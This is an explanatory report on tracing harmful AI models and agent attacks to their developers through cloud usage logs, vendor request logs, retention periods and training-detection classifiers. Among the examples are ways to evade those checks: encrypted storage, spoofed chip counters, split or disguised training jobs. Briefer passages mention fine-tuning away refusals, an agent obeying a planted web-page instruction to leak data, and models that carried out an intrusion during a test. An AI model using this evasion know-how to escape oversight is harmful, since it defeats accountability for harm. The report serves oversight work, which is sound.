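# Tracing harmful AI models and misuse back to their developers through cloud records

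## What tracing a harmful model or attack involves

After an AI system causes harm, investigators may need to find out who built it or who was running it. Much of the evidence is held by cloud companies, which rent out the computers that developers use to train and run AI models, and by companies that sell access to models over the internet. Both keep records about their customers, mostly for billing and security. Tracing means using those records, together with evidence from the incident itself, to identify the person who built or ran the system.

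Investigators can start with different evidence. A model of unknown origin may turn up on a public download site, where it gives competent help with making a weapon. The profile that uploaded it is two days old, and nobody admits to having made it. The investigators have the entire model but don't know who developed it. In other cases, a company's private model leaks because an intruder or an employee copied the file. The company recognises its own model at once, but investigators still need to find out who took the file and who is running copies of it now. An attack on a network may also be carried out by an AI agent, a program in which a model plans and then acts by browsing, sending messages or running code. The victim then has a log of what the agent did but no copy of the model. This happened to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, after an intrusion in July 2026.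 According to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), it had more than 17,000 recorded events and did not know which model had produced them.

### Training, running and renting

A modern AI model consists mainly of a very large set of numbers, called weights. To train the model, a developer runs software that repeatedly shows it examples, measures the error in its predictions, and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce that error. One run of this software is called a training job. During the job, the developer saves copies of the weights, called checkpoints. The final weights are stored in one or more files, and anyone who has those files can run the model.

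They can also change it by fine-tuning, which continues the model's training on a smaller set of new examples. Fine-tuning usually costs a tiny fraction of what the original training did, and it can stop a model from refusing dangerous requests. A harmful model may therefore have two unconnected makers, the developer of the base model and the person who altered it.

The most capable models need data centres with tens of thousands of specialised chips. Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024), in *Governing Through the Cloud*, point out that these data centres cost so much up front that developers often rent machines from firms called compute providers. The customer opens an account, chooses machines, loads its own software and pays for the time. To bill the customer, the provider needs to know which chips the account used and for how long. Heim and colleagues think the provider could probably also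 tell a large training job from the large-scale running of a finished model, and estimate how much computation each used. It could not check finer details, such as what data went into the training, without looking directly at the customer's code or data.

A model vendor's customers send requests to a model and receive answers without handling the weights. Chocron, Gressel and colleagues (2026) assume in *Who Owns This Agent?* that a vendor keeps, for a limited time, a log of every request with its answer, the time, the session and the account. The vendor can then read what a customer asked, but cannot see what the customer's software did with the answer.

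The two businesses overlap. Google is in both, and vendors often rent machines from cloud companies. Anthropic, for example, sells access to its Claude models and has partnerships with the cloud arms of Amazon and Google. An investigator who asks the cloud company about a particular request to Claude may learn only that Anthropic was using the machines, and would then have to ask Anthropic for the customer's name. Someone who downloads a model and runs it on their own hardware leaves no such records with either kind of company, so Chocron and colleagues exclude that case from their tracing method.

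### The chain from harm to a person

A complete trace has four points, and investigators have to connect each to the next.

1. **Evidence of harm.** This is whatever remains at the scene: a model file, server logs, messages, network addresses.
2. **A model or a session.** Investigators work out which known model the file derives from, or which session at which vendor produced the agent's actions.
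3. **An account or a training job.** They match the session to a customer's account, or the weights to a particular run on particular machines, which in turn belonged to an account.
4. **A responsible person.** They establish who stood behind the account, which may carry a false name, a company's name or the name of someone whose password a thief was using.

Which step is hardest depends on the case. When a model's origin is unknown, investigators can examine the weights for as long as they like, but they must then connect the file to a training job that may have ended a year earlier. When a model has leaked, that connection is very easy to make, but investigators must trace both the theft and everyone now running a copy. After an attack by an agent, the difficulty comes at the start. The victim sees the agent's actions and the vendor sees the requests, but Chocron and colleagues note that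 neither can link the agent to an account from what it sees alone.

A single missing record can be enough to stop a trace. In *Attribution of Malicious Cyber Incidents*, a 2016 essay for the Hoover Institution, Lin imagines an intruder in Greece who attacks a US Defense Department computer in San Francisco through a computer in Arkansas that belongs to Karen, who is 84. Investigators find the Arkansas computer's network address in the Defense Department's logs and subpoena the internet company that owns the address for the subscriber's name. The company can't provide a name if it no longer has records of who held the address, or if many customers share it. Investigators then can't find Karen's computer to examine it, though it may still contain malicious software that contacts an address in Greece.

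### Where the proposal comes from

Investigators have used hosting and network records for decades. Three policy papers from 2023 and 2024 set out the newer idea of keeping cloud records partly to trace AI models.

*Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023) is mainly about what a developer can do when a model proves dangerous after release, such as blocking users, removing features or shutting the model down. These measures work only while the developer controls access to the model. For models that have been published or stolen, O'Brien and colleagues turn to compute providers in an appendix, reasoning that most large-scale running of AI takes place on those providers' machines. One tool they list is "post-incident attribution", which starts with finding out who rented the compute and who developed the base model. A footnote adds the questions of whether the model derives from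 another, whether someone stole it and who is liable. They expected the difficulty to vary a good deal from case to case, and thought that harder cases might need more intrusive methods. They also wrote that the ability to trace an incident to a compute provider still needed work, so there was not yet a dependable way to find the provider whose records would be used.

Egan and Heim (2023), in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, proposed requiring US cloud providers to establish who their customers are, as banks must, including the people who own or control a client company. Providers had no such duty at the time, even for customers renting the most advanced chips. Under the proposal, they would check a company's registration, directors and owners, and keep records partly "to aid in investigations". The scheme's larger aims were to give early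 warning of new capabilities and to target export controls better. In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed a rule on identifying foreign cloud customers. In November 2026 it issued an interim final rule on remote use of restricted AI hardware in data centres around the world, as Haslam (2026) reported in *New US rules aim to close loophole, restrict Chinese firms’ remote access*.

Heim and colleagues then made tracing part of a wider scheme, in which compute providers would secure systems, keep records, verify what customers do and enforce rules. The records would show governments how AI development is going, tie customers to real legal entities, and allow "post-incident attributions and forensics". They compare records kept for this last purpose with those that financial and telecommunications firms must keep for law enforcement. One reason they give for making record keeping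 a legal duty is that developers doing something unlawful may not keep adequate records of their own.

A compute provider's usage records are more like telephone records than bank records. A bank's record of a transfer describes the transfer itself, which is what investigators want to know about. A list of telephone calls gives the parties, times and durations but leaves out the conversation. Similarly, a usage record can show that an account used a thousand chips for three weeks in March without showing which model it produced.

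These three papers are not fully independent of one another. The appendix by O'Brien and colleagues draws heavily on unpublished work by Lennart Heim, an author of the other two, and the 2024 paper cites the appendix for the point about attribution. All three are proposals, and none tests whether a trace succeeds. They also focus on the largest developers. Egan and Heim suggested applying identity checks starting at about the amount of computation used for GPT-4, which cost an estimated $50 million to train, and they accepted that some dangerous models need far less computation. Fine-tuning a published model to do harm would normally fall well below that threshold. In that case, the ordinary account records that providers keep for their own reasons may matter more than anything the scheme would add.

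### What tracing is for, and the doubt about it

The most immediate reason for tracing is to stop ongoing harm. A vendor that knows which account is behind an agent can warn the customer, slow the account down or close it. A compute provider can switch off the machines. Neither needs to know the customer's real identity, so the trace can end at the account. O'Brien and colleagues similarly note that authorities shut down the servers of websites that sell illegal drugs, even though the people behind the sites often stay anonymous.

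To award damages or punish someone, a court needs an identified person or company. Heim and colleagues call information about developers and their activities critical for assigning liability. Deterrence also depends on identification, since an offender nobody can identify has no punishment to fear. Lin adds that an intruder can never be fully confident of staying hidden, and that deterrence rests on this risk. If he is right, records can discourage some people even though many traces fail. They will do less to discourage someone who knows which records exist and avoids leaving any.

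Tracing also helps people learn from failures, including those caused by people who meant no harm. Chocron and colleagues describe a badly configured price-checking agent that overwhelms another company's service with requests. The company sees the traffic but doesn't know whom to contact, and the agent's owner may not know about the problem. Tracing the agent to its owner would let the owner fix it.

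The obvious objection to tracing is that it comes after the damage. O'Brien and colleagues say that "prevention is the best cure", by which they mean testing models and assessing their risks before release. The catastrophes that worry them include events with several million deaths, and no later finding of liability would make up for one of those. This objection seems decisive against relying on tracing in place of prevention. It is weaker where harm continues or repeats, as when strangers keep running leaked weights or one operator sends agents against a series of victims. In those cases, a quick trace may still protect later victims.

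Chocron and colleagues say in their introduction that there is no reliable way to trace a harmful agent to its owner. Later in the paper, they argue more carefully and convincingly that the problem is speed. Investigators can already trace a single incident through platform records, payment trails and legal orders, but each case requires a separate investigation across several organisations, and agents can cause incidents faster than people can investigate them.

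### Technical attribution and legal blame

Lin separates three answers to the question of who is responsible for an intrusion: a machine, the person who set the intrusion in motion, and the party that bears ultimate responsibility. Logs and forensic tests help most with identifying the machine. They help less with the person, because an address registered to someone called George does not prove that George was at the keyboard. Identifying the party ultimately responsible involves law, policy and politics as well as fact. In Lin's story, the man in Greece is a Chinese citizen who belongs to a Russian criminal group. The head of the group recently had dinner with a friend in Russian intelligence, who complained about a Defense Department facility in San Francisco. The two men never mentioned computers. Even a perfect record of every machine on the route would not settle whether Russia was behind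 the attack.

Technical attribution is the factual work of connecting harm to a model, session, account or person. Legal blame is a judgement about what that person owed to others and whether they failed in that duty. Heim and colleagues further divide the factual work into forensics, the search for the origin of a fault, and attribution, the search for the parties responsible, and an investigation may succeed at one and fail at the other.

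Knowing whose AI agent carried out an attack is weaker evidence of blame than knowing who carried out an ordinary hack, because the person who deployed the agent may not have intended the attack. OpenAI's models carried out the Hugging Face intrusion during a test, and the company described their actions as "unintended". That description addresses intent but not whether the company took enough care. Chocron and colleagues also describe an agent that reads a web page where a stranger has planted an instruction, obeys it, and starts sending out private data. The vendor's log would lead correctly to the account of the agent's owner, but the stranger might not appear in the vendor's customer records.

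## What cloud providers and model vendors record

Compute providers already keep many of the records that a trace would need. Heim and colleagues rate record keeping as "highly feasible" because providers already collect the data to bill customers, detect fraud and fix technical faults. In *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, Ansari (2026) rates provider metadata and billing records "currently deployable", the highest of four feasibility grades. But some of the records investigators would most want exist only if the customer asked for them.

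A hypothetical example shows where the records come from. A man opens a cloud account under the name Paul Reed. He plans to fine-tune a published language model with 8 billion weights so that it stops refusing questions about making weapons, then download the result and delete everything. He rents one machine with eight AI chips for ten hours.

### Opening the account

When Reed signs up, the provider records what he enters: a name, an email address, a phone number, a card number and sometimes a government identity document. It also records details his browser sends automatically, such as his internet address, device type and language. Providers do all this by default. Heim and colleagues warn that customers can fake much of this information, so the record proves only that someone using these details opened the account at that time. A successful payment is more useful because the card company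 has its own records of the cardholder, though Reed may have stolen the card.

AWS, Amazon's cloud business, logs an event whenever a user signs in to an account, which ties the account to an IP address at a particular time. If the address belongs to a home connection, the internet provider may be able to name the subscriber. If the user connects through a service that hides their address, the entry leads only to that service. A long list of sign-ins gives investigators a better chance of finding the user's own address than a single one, because the user has to remember to use the service every time.

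### Renting the machine

Reed now creates a storage folder and starts his machine, and the provider records both actions in a management log. At AWS, this log is on by default and customers can't alter it, according to AWS's *Working with CloudTrail event history*. Google's equivalent records when users create machines or change permissions, and Google Cloud's *Cloud Audit Logs overview* says that customers can't turn it off. When Reed later deletes the machine, the provider logs the deletion and the earlier entries remain.

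Searching the log can be slow. Each search of AWS's standard event history covers only one account in one region, a geographic area where AWS groups its data centres. Investigators who don't know which region Reed's rented machine was in have to search each region separately, unless he had already set up a broader log.

A management log records what was done through an account, but an intruder may have done it. AWS describes a scenario in which an attacker exploits a flaw in a web application, steals the credentials of the machine running it, and uses them to reach Bedrock, Amazon's service for running AI models. The log entries would then point to the victim's account. Timing can give investigators another clue. *56 AWS API calls in 141 milliseconds*, by the security software company Elastic, uses AWS's management log to describe an AI-run intrusion that involved eight identities and four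 accounts over 16 days. Nobody can type that many commands that fast, so software must have issued them, but an ordinary script could be as fast as an AI agent, so the speed alone doesn't show that a model was involved.

The provider assigns the machine an address from a pool so that it can be reached from the internet. Investigators often start with such an address, copied from a victim's server log, and need to know whose machine was using it. The provider must track these assignments to deliver traffic to the right machine, so the record doesn't depend on the customer's settings. When Reed gives up the machine, the address returns to the pool and may soon go to another customer, so a request that includes the address but not the exact time can lead to the wrong account. Even with the right time, the record identifies only a machine, which someone else may have broken into.

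Network flow summaries list which addresses exchanged data, when, and how much, but not the content. Large cloud companies offer them to customers, who generally have to turn them on. Whether or not Reed does, providers meter the data that enters and leaves their clusters, and Heim and colleagues note that they sometimes charge for it. Reed's model takes up about 16 gigabytes, at two bytes per weight. A flow summary would show roughly that much data arriving from a model-hosting site before the job and a similar amount leaving afterwards. Metered totals might show only the amounts. In either case, the data could be something else of the same size, such as a collection of videos.

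### Running the job

The provider bills Reed for using eight chips for ten hours. It keeps usage records like this for every customer, which Heim and colleagues consider very difficult or impossible for the customer to falsify.

Usage records also let the provider calculate the most computation Reed could have done, by multiplying the number of chips by their top speed and the time used. If each chip can perform 10^15 operations a second, the maximum for eight chips over 36,000 seconds is about 2.9 × 10^20 operations. A real job might use 40 per cent of that. The 2023 US executive order on AI, which the government revoked in January 2025, required developers to report training runs above 10^26 operations. Reed's maximum is about 350,000 times smaller, so he would not have had to report his job under a rule with that threshold.

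The bill doesn't show how Reed used his ten hours. He could have run one fine-tuning job or several, or left the machine idle. Hardware measurements, such as power draw, chip activity, memory use, and traffic between chips, help show what happened. Providers widely collect power and network measurements to keep their clusters healthy, and some also collect data from individual chips. Heim and colleagues interviewed six commercial providers between October 2023 and February 2024, and report that firms often use such data to understand customers' workloads and improve their services. Traffic between chips can show that they were working on the same task, even if nobody can identify the task.

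### Saving and downloading the weights

When training ends, Reed's software saves the new weights in his storage folder. The provider's system records the file's name, size and time of creation, and keeps the file until he deletes it. If investigators get to the file before then, they may be able to compare its hash with that of the harmful model. A hash is a short string that a program computes from a file's contents. If the hashing method is suitable, two files with the same hash are almost certainly identical. But changing a single weight produces a different hash, so two models may be closely related even if their hashes don't match. Storage systems commonly compute checksums to catch copying errors, but some are too weak to prove that two files match.

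The download matters most to investigators, but by default it leaves little detail. AWS treats reading or writing a stored file as a "data event", and its *Logging data events* explains that customers must turn on logging for these events and pay extra for it. Google Cloud's *Best practices for Cloud Audit Logs* says that its logs of access to data are also off by default, except for BigQuery, a database service. Reed has no reason to pay for a record of his own download. He could also copy the weights straight from the rented machine to his computer without using the storage service. A log of file reads would then contain nothing, even if he had turned it on. Investigators would have to rely on the 16 gigabytes of outgoing traffic.

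A company that fears theft of its own model is in a better position because it controls the logging settings, but it has to turn on the logging before the theft. AWS lets customers log only selected events, so a developer can pay to record every read of the folder that holds its weights without logging all its other files.

These settings determine which logs the customer gets, but the provider may have internal records even when the customer's log is empty. Heim and colleagues point out that no major provider publishes exactly how it allocates, measures and bills usage, though every provider must have systems that track usage accurately.

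### Recognising a training job

If investigators suspect that someone fine-tuned a model during a certain week, identifying which accounts were training models that week would help. Heim and colleagues call this kind of identification workload classification, and judge it "likely feasible" for very large jobs. In 2024 they expected a leading developer's training job to use tens of thousands of chips at a fairly constant rate, with regular patterns of traffic between the chips and little traffic to the internet. Reed's job might show the same patterns, but it is too small to stand out.

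Classifiers trained on a public dataset of more than 3,000 workloads had reached 95 per cent accuracy at distinguishing AI workloads across ten model designs. Heim and colleagues doubted that the classifiers would be as accurate in a commercial cloud, because the researchers mostly ran the workloads themselves on a few kinds of hardware. They also thought a 5 per cent error rate might be too high if each mistake meant reporting an innocent customer to a regulator.

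Ansari wrote in April 2026 that no one had systematically tested whether customers could evade such classifiers. Two months later, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) reported such a test in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*. They ran 1,404 jobs on nine types of Nvidia chip and read nine built-in counters once a second, including power, temperature, memory use and how busy the chip was. Their program relied on physical differences between training a model and running it, and never looked at weights or data. Running a model only requires the chip to compute the output, while training also requires it to work out how each weight contributed to the error, which takes about twice as much computation as producing the output. Training on a given amount of text therefore uses about three times as much energy as running the model on it.

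The program distinguished training from other work with 98.2 per cent accuracy. It detected 98.9 per cent of training and wrongly flagged 3.1 per cent of everything else. Rahman and Tajdari then disguised training using 20 families of methods, such as mixing it with ordinary use of a model or imitating cryptocurrency mining. They tested the program on each family after leaving that family out of its training examples. It still detected at least 99.6 per cent of disguised jobs that used several chips together. The hardest jobs to detect ran on a single chip and were designed by someone who had studied an earlier version of the program. It detected between 43 and 87 per cent of these when their disguises were left out of its training examples. Reed's eight-chip job would probably be easier to recognise, provided someone had recorded the counters. Nine readings a second from each of eight chips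 come to about 2.6 million numbers over ten hours, which is very little data to store.

Even a small error rate can make most flags false when training is rare. Suppose that 100 of 10,000 workloads on a cloud are training jobs. At the rates Rahman and Tajdari measured, the program would correctly flag about 99 of them and wrongly flag about 303 other workloads, so three flags in four would be false. A flag alone would be a poor basis for accusing a customer, but the program would still reduce 10,000 candidates to about 400 whose other records investigators could compare with the evidence.

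The results also depend on the counter readings being genuine. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) point out in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* that whoever controls the machine's software can invent readings or replay old ones from a permitted job. They instead clamped a current probe around the power cables of a single Nvidia H200 chip and made 930 five-second recordings, covering 17 language models and 25 kinds of non-AI work. Their classifier distinguished between training, running a model and non-AI work with 97 per cent accuracy, even for models it hadn't seen. Updating the weights was the most recognisable part of training.

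Low-rank adaptation, a kind of fine-tuning that saves computing resources by changing only a small fraction of the parameters, was harder to detect when Gargiulo and Kulp hid it among ordinary use of the model. Their classifier detected it 48 to 88 per cent of the time, and at least 98 per cent of the time when they added a rule for detecting the brief drop in power during each update. These results all come from one chip, and a provider would need to install probes on its machines to use the method.

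A power meter for a whole data centre is easier to install but less useful for finding someone like Reed. In *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) looked for the rise and fall in power, about once a second, as thousands of chips alternate between calculating and exchanging results. In simulated data, they detected at least 96 per cent of undisguised training runs with a 1 per cent false-alarm rate. But they were looking for a single job that dominates the facility. Their simulated data centres without such a job still ran four small training jobs and four fine-tuning jobs in the background, and Reed's ten hours would be part of that background. Other work with a similar rhythm can also cause false alarms.

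A customer can make a workload harder to classify by dividing it. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) recommends assuming that many apparently separate cloud customers may be working for one person, who splits a job among them or runs its parts one after another. It also warns against relying on numerical precision (how many digits the chip uses in its calculations), because some developers train at the low precision associated with running models. Watching for repeated changes to weights in memory might work better, though the paper estimates that this could take up to three years to develop.

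Even a perfect classifier would not show that Reed's job was harmful. Shavit (2023) observes in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* that training a model for crime uses the same hardware as training one for public benefit, and that the two differ at most in their code and data. A provider can't check either without opening the customer's files. Classification can help investigators find accounts to examine, but they need other evidence to link an account to the harmful model. The amount of computation may help, and a later section considers how well it can be matched to a particular model.

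### Requests and answers at a model vendor

A vendor's log of requests and answers can reveal much more about what a customer wanted. Chocron and colleagues' tracing method depends on such logs. If an agent involved in an attack sent an unusual phrase to its model, a vendor that kept the text could search for the phrase and find the account.

A vendor's policy and its contract with the customer determine whether the text of requests is available. Some vendors agree not to keep this text for certain business customers. They still need to measure each account's usage for billing, so investigators may be able to compare the times and sizes of requests with the AI agent's actions. This is weaker evidence than the text, since a busy vendor may have many accounts active at the same moment.

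When a cloud company runs the model, investigators may have to combine different kinds of logs. AWS classes some activity on Bedrock models as data events, which it logs only if the customer chooses to. An entry showing that an account called a model might not include the prompt.

A full text log would prove that a request was sent with the account's credentials and what answer came back, but not that a person wrote the request, because an agent's software writes most of its own requests. Investigators would still need the victim's logs to learn what the software did with the answer. If Reed had used a vendor's fine-tuning service instead of renting a machine, the vendor would have received his training examples and could have seen what he was trying to do.

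### What the provider cannot see

Compute providers generally choose not to look at their customers' files. Heim and colleagues report that providers access customer data without permission only when they must to keep the cluster working or when the law compels them. If Reed uses ordinary cloud storage, investigators may therefore be able to obtain his training data and checkpoints with a legal order. Some technical and business arrangements leave the provider with much less to hand over.

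**Customer-encrypted storage.** Cloud companies routinely encrypt stored files, but they can usually decrypt them if they also manage the keys. If a developer encrypts files before uploading them and keeps the key, the provider has only unreadable data with a size and a date. The hash of an encrypted file also won't match the hash of the model weights inside it.

**Hardware-protected computing.** Some processors, such as Nvidia's H100, can isolate a customer's code and data while a job is running, so that even the provider can't read them. This is called confidential computing. The provider still knows who rented the chips and for how long. Heim and colleagues hope that the same technology will let customers prove facts about a job, such as which data they used, without revealing anything else. As of 2024, nobody had fully validated this in commercial use. It also requires the customer's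 cooperation, which Reed would be unlikely to offer.

A cloud customer normally rents a virtual machine, which runs under software that the provider controls. A bare-metal customer rents the whole physical computer and usually controls its operating system. This makes the chip counters in particular less reliable, because the customer could send false readings. When Rahman and Tajdari consider a dishonest cloud customer, they assume that the provider still controls the underlying system. In *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance*, Saleh K. (2026) also warns that current chips offer few measurements an outsider can trust, and that capable users can modify them. The provider can still measure power and network traffic from outside the machine.

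A reseller rents machines from a provider and rents them out to its own customers. The provider's usage records may be accurate, but they list the reseller as the customer. Investigators need the reseller's records to find Reed, and the reseller may have checked his identity poorly or not at all.

Ansari adds that each provider has only its own metadata, which doesn't cover privately owned machines. If Reed prepares his data with one provider, trains with another and stores the weights with a third, each company holds one part of the trace and may have no reason to connect it to the other parts.

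### The records each situation requires

The records investigators need depend on what they start with. For each of the three situations in the opening section, the table lists the minimum records for a full trace and the gap most likely to stop it. In all three, investigators also need identity and payment details for the account they find.

| Situation | Records needed to reach an account | Most likely gap |
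|---|---|---|
| A model of unknown origin | Usage records showing which accounts had enough chips at the right time, plus a stored checkpoint or file hash that connects one of them to the model | The customer deleted the files, and many accounts fit the usage |
| A leaked model | To find the thief: a log of reads of the weights, plus sign-in and management logs for the credentials used. To find people running copies: address assignments for their machines | The developer had not turned on logging of file reads |
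| An attack by an AI agent | The vendor's log of requests and answers, with times and accounts. If the agent's software ran on a rented machine, the address assignment at the time of the attack can provide a second route | The vendor did not keep the text, or the attacker ran the model privately |

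## How long the records are kept

Providers and vendors delete many of these records on a schedule, often within three months. Customers can usually pay to keep their own logs for years, which helps a developer worried about theft. Reed doesn't want to keep a record of what he did, so tracing him depends on the default retention periods and on whatever the provider keeps for its own purposes.

### Management and network logs

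AWS customers can search the past 90 days of management events, according to AWS's *How CloudTrail works*. Microsoft's cloud, Azure, keeps entries for 90 days and then deletes them, according to *Activity log in Azure Monitor*. Microsoft says this log is the only place where Azure stores who created a resource, such as a virtual machine. Google Cloud keeps its equivalent log for 400 days, and customers cannot change that period.

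Google Cloud keeps data access logs, which would show who read a file of model weights, for only 30 days by default once a customer has turned them on. The customer can set any period from 1 to 3,650 days, so an intruder who gained control of this setting could reduce it to one day. Customers can guard against this by creating a separate store for their logs and locking it against changes.

Customers who want a longer history have to arrange it before the entries expire. AWS will deliver a continuing copy of management events to the customer's own storage, where the files stay until the customer deletes them. The first copy is free apart from storage. AWS's searchable log database, CloudTrail Lake, can hold events for up to 3,653 days, or about ten years, according to AWS's *Create an event data store for CloudTrail events with the console*, but AWS's *CloudTrail Lake availability change*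 announced that the service would close to new customers on 31 May 2026. Azure customers can keep exported entries for up to 12 years.

The default periods vary much more for network flow logs, which are recorded only if the customer turns them on. Google Cloud's *VPC Flow Logs* gives a default of 30 days. Azure keeps flow logs forever unless the customer sets a limit of 1 to 365 days, according to Microsoft's *Network Watcher pricing*. AWS lets the customer choose where to store them. One option, CloudWatch, keeps logs indefinitely by default, as the security company Tenable notes in *3.7 Ensure VPC flow logging is enabled in all VPCs*.

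Google's flow logs also record only a sample of the traffic and estimate the rest. They are more likely to record a connection that carries more data, so Reed's 16-gigabyte download would probably appear, with an approximate size.

Tenable recommends keeping flow logs for at least 365 days because organisations take 210 days on average to notice a breach. If a developer takes that long to notice an intruder in its account, a 90-day management log will no longer cover the first 120 days of the intrusion, when the weights may have been stolen.

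Billing records probably outlast most default logs, since a company needs them for its accounts and for payment disputes, but they may lose detail over time. An invoice that gives Reed's total spending on chips for March is much less useful than a record of the ten hours in which he used them.

### Requests and answers

Vendors keep the text of requests for about as long as they need it to detect misuse. OpenAI keeps the requests and answers that business customers send through its API, which lets their software use a model, for up to 30 days by default. Under its terms of November 2026, it can keep them longer if the law requires it or if it reasonably needs them to protect its services or other people from harm. It keeps data from its fine-tuning service until the customer deletes it. If Reed had used that service and not deleted his training examples, they could have outlasted every log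 of his requests.

Anthropic's *How long do you store my organization's data?* also gives 30 days for its API, as a maximum. For its most capable models, 30 days has been the minimum since 9 June 2026. Anthropic's *Covered Models* listed six of these models in November 2026, including Claude Fable 5.2, which is generally available, and Claude Mythos 5.2, which only approved partners can use. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* explains that some attacks become visible only across many requests. For example, an attacker may send hundreds of slightly different versions of a forbidden question, hoping the model will answer one.

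Google kept prompts and answers from its Gemini API for 55 days as of February 2026, according to Google's *Abuse monitoring*. Google Cloud, a separate service, logged prompts to Google's own language models for abuse monitoring only if the customer did not pay by invoice, as of September 2025. Customers whose prompts were logged could ask for an exemption.

If Anthropic's automated systems flag a chat as breaking its rules, the company can keep the text for up to two years and the systems' scores for up to seven. In the last five of those years, an investigator might learn that the systems had flagged an account but be unable to read what the customer wrote. These longer periods apply only if the systems detect the misuse, so an attacker who divides a job into harmless-looking requests may leave no record after the first month.

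Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?* says that, for consumer Claude accounts, the company removes deleted chats from its storage within 30 days. If the user allows training on their chats, Anthropic may keep a copy for up to five years with identifying details removed. That copy might contain the phrase an investigator is looking for, but without those details it would be a poor way to find the account.

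### Contracts for zero retention

OpenAI has to approve each business customer that wants a zero-retention contract, under which it deletes the customer's text as soon as it has processed a request. Anthropic stopped offering zero retention for its most capable models in June 2026, but many companies in regulated industries objected. In September, Anthropic announced a compromise in *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*. Automated systems still look for patterns of misuse over time, but customers can store the underlying data in their own cloud accounts and hold the encryption keys. The technology news site The Stack reported that customers also decide how long to keep the data. Until the system is ready, Anthropic is letting eligible customers use some of these models with zero retention.

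OpenAI had announced a similar system a few weeks earlier in *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026). When the system detects a risk, OpenAI learns the type of activity and its severity, but its staff can't read the text. An investigator who wants the requests behind an attack may therefore have to get them from OpenAI's customer.

That may matter less than it appears, because most customers with these contracts are established companies. A criminal is more likely to steal a company's password than to sign such a contract, and the company would then be a victim with good reason to help. The trace could still fail if the company kept its data for only a few days. OpenAI can withdraw zero retention from a customer to investigate a severe risk, but it must first notify the customer in writing, which would warn a suspect.

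### The two-year clause

The U.S. Department of Commerce's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule* (January 2024) would require American cloud providers to keep identifying information about foreign customers for at least two years after an account is closed or last accessed. The rule was still a proposal in March 2025.

The clause covers these records:

- the customer's name, address, email address and telephone number, and the places from which they will use the service
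- the source of payment, such as a card number or a cryptocurrency wallet
- the internet addresses used to reach or manage the account, with dates and times, where these help to confirm who controls it
- the documents or other methods the provider used to check the customer's identity, and the results
- for a company, the same kinds of information about any foreign owners behind it

The list doesn't include the machines a customer rented, the hours they ran, the files it stored or the data it sent. The clause also doesn't apply if the customer and all its owners are American. If Reed is American, the rule would not stop his provider from deleting his details the day he left.

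The proposal grew out of a 2021 presidential order. According to *Cloud Services Compliance*, by Bombach, Brennan and colleagues, the order cited how difficult it is to obtain information through legal process before someone destroys the evidence. The two-year clause would reduce that problem, but only for identity records.

### A worked timeline

Suppose Reed fine-tunes his model on 10 March 2025 and closes his account on 10 April. In June 2026, someone posts the weights on a public download site. On 12 October, an AI agent running the model attacks a hospital's network. Investigators ask Reed's provider for its records on 10 December 2026, 640 days after he trained the model.

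The table applies each period to his job. It assumes that closing the account didn't cause the provider to delete anything sooner.

| Record of Reed's job | Retention period | Expiry date | Available on 10 December 2026? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google Cloud's file-access and network flow logs, if Reed had turned them on | 30 days by default | 9 April 2025 | No |
| Management log at AWS or Azure | 90 days | 8 June 2025 | No |
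| Management log at Google Cloud | 400 days | 14 April 2026 | No |
| Logs copied to Reed's own storage | Reed's choice | Whenever he deletes them | Almost certainly not |
| Identity, payment and access records under the proposed US rule, if Reed is foreign | At least two years after closure | 10 April 2027 at the earliest | Yes |
| Detailed usage and billing records | Not set by the proposed rule | Depends on the provider | Possibly |

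Even the 400-day log expires about two months before the weights become public. Nobody could have requested it in time, because nobody yet knew there was a harmful model to trace.

The investigators have a better chance of finding whoever ran the attack. If the agent's software was on a machine rented from AWS on 12 October, the management log entry for starting that machine lasts until 10 January 2027. They might identify the attacker but have no way to find Reed, who could be a different person.

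If the agent used a vendor's model instead of Reed's, a 30-day log of its requests would expire on 11 November and a 55-day log on 6 December, both before the investigators ask on 10 December. The vendor would still have the text of the requests only if it had flagged the text or had another reason to keep it.

### Why a name is not enough

In December 2026, the proposed rule would leave investigators with Reed's name, card number and sign-in addresses, if the details he gave were true, but they wouldn't yet know that they were looking for him. Suppose his provider had 50,000 foreign customers in March 2025, and 400 of them rented at least eight suitable chips for ten hours that month. The investigators would need usage records to narrow the 50,000 accounts to those 400, which they could then compare with other evidence. Sign-in times would hardly help, because innocent customers sign in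 too.

The remaining records are far more useful if investigators have a clue about the person. The profile that posted the weights might have used the same email address as Reed's cloud account, or someone might have signed in to both from the same internet address. The provider could then find him by searching its identity records, even if it no longer had records of what he rented. The match would connect him to the upload, but investigators would still lack evidence that he trained the model.

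Without identity records, usage records could show that account 48213 rented eight chips for ten hours on 10 March, but not who held the account.

### Preservation requests

A preservation request requires a provider to keep records it already has while investigators seek an order to obtain them. Under US law, a request lasts 90 days and investigators can renew it. EU law has an equivalent procedure. A later section covers the orders that give investigators access to the records.

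The date of a preservation request often matters more than how long the preservation lasts. If the hospital's attacker used a model whose vendor keeps the text of users' requests for 30 days, a preservation request on 1 November would save the text from 12 October ten days before it was due to be deleted. The vendor would then have to keep it until 30 January 2027, and a 90-day renewal would extend that to 30 April. A preservation request on 10 December would be too late to save any of that text, even if investigators renewed it repeatedly.

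Investigators can't get the records of Reed's training job for the same reason. A preservation request stops future deletion, but it can't restore a log that the provider deleted in June 2025. Backups might occasionally hold a copy, but investigators can't rely on that.

Investigators also need to know which company to ask. Hugging Face didn't know this after its intrusion, and if a company keeps logs for only 30 days, another day of records is deleted each day a victim spends finding out. Investigators could send requests to several likely vendors. But unless they can name an account, or give a narrow time range and a distinctive phrase, a vendor might have to preserve all its customers' text to be sure of keeping the right customer's.

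Victims may be able to act sooner by contacting the vendor themselves. OpenAI's terms allow it to keep logs longer to protect third parties from harm, and Anthropic keeps data under safety investigation beyond 30 days. A convincing report from the hospital in October could lead either company to save the records before a formal request arrived. If the vendor kept no text because of a zero-retention contract, even an immediate report could not recover it.

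### The case against keeping records longer

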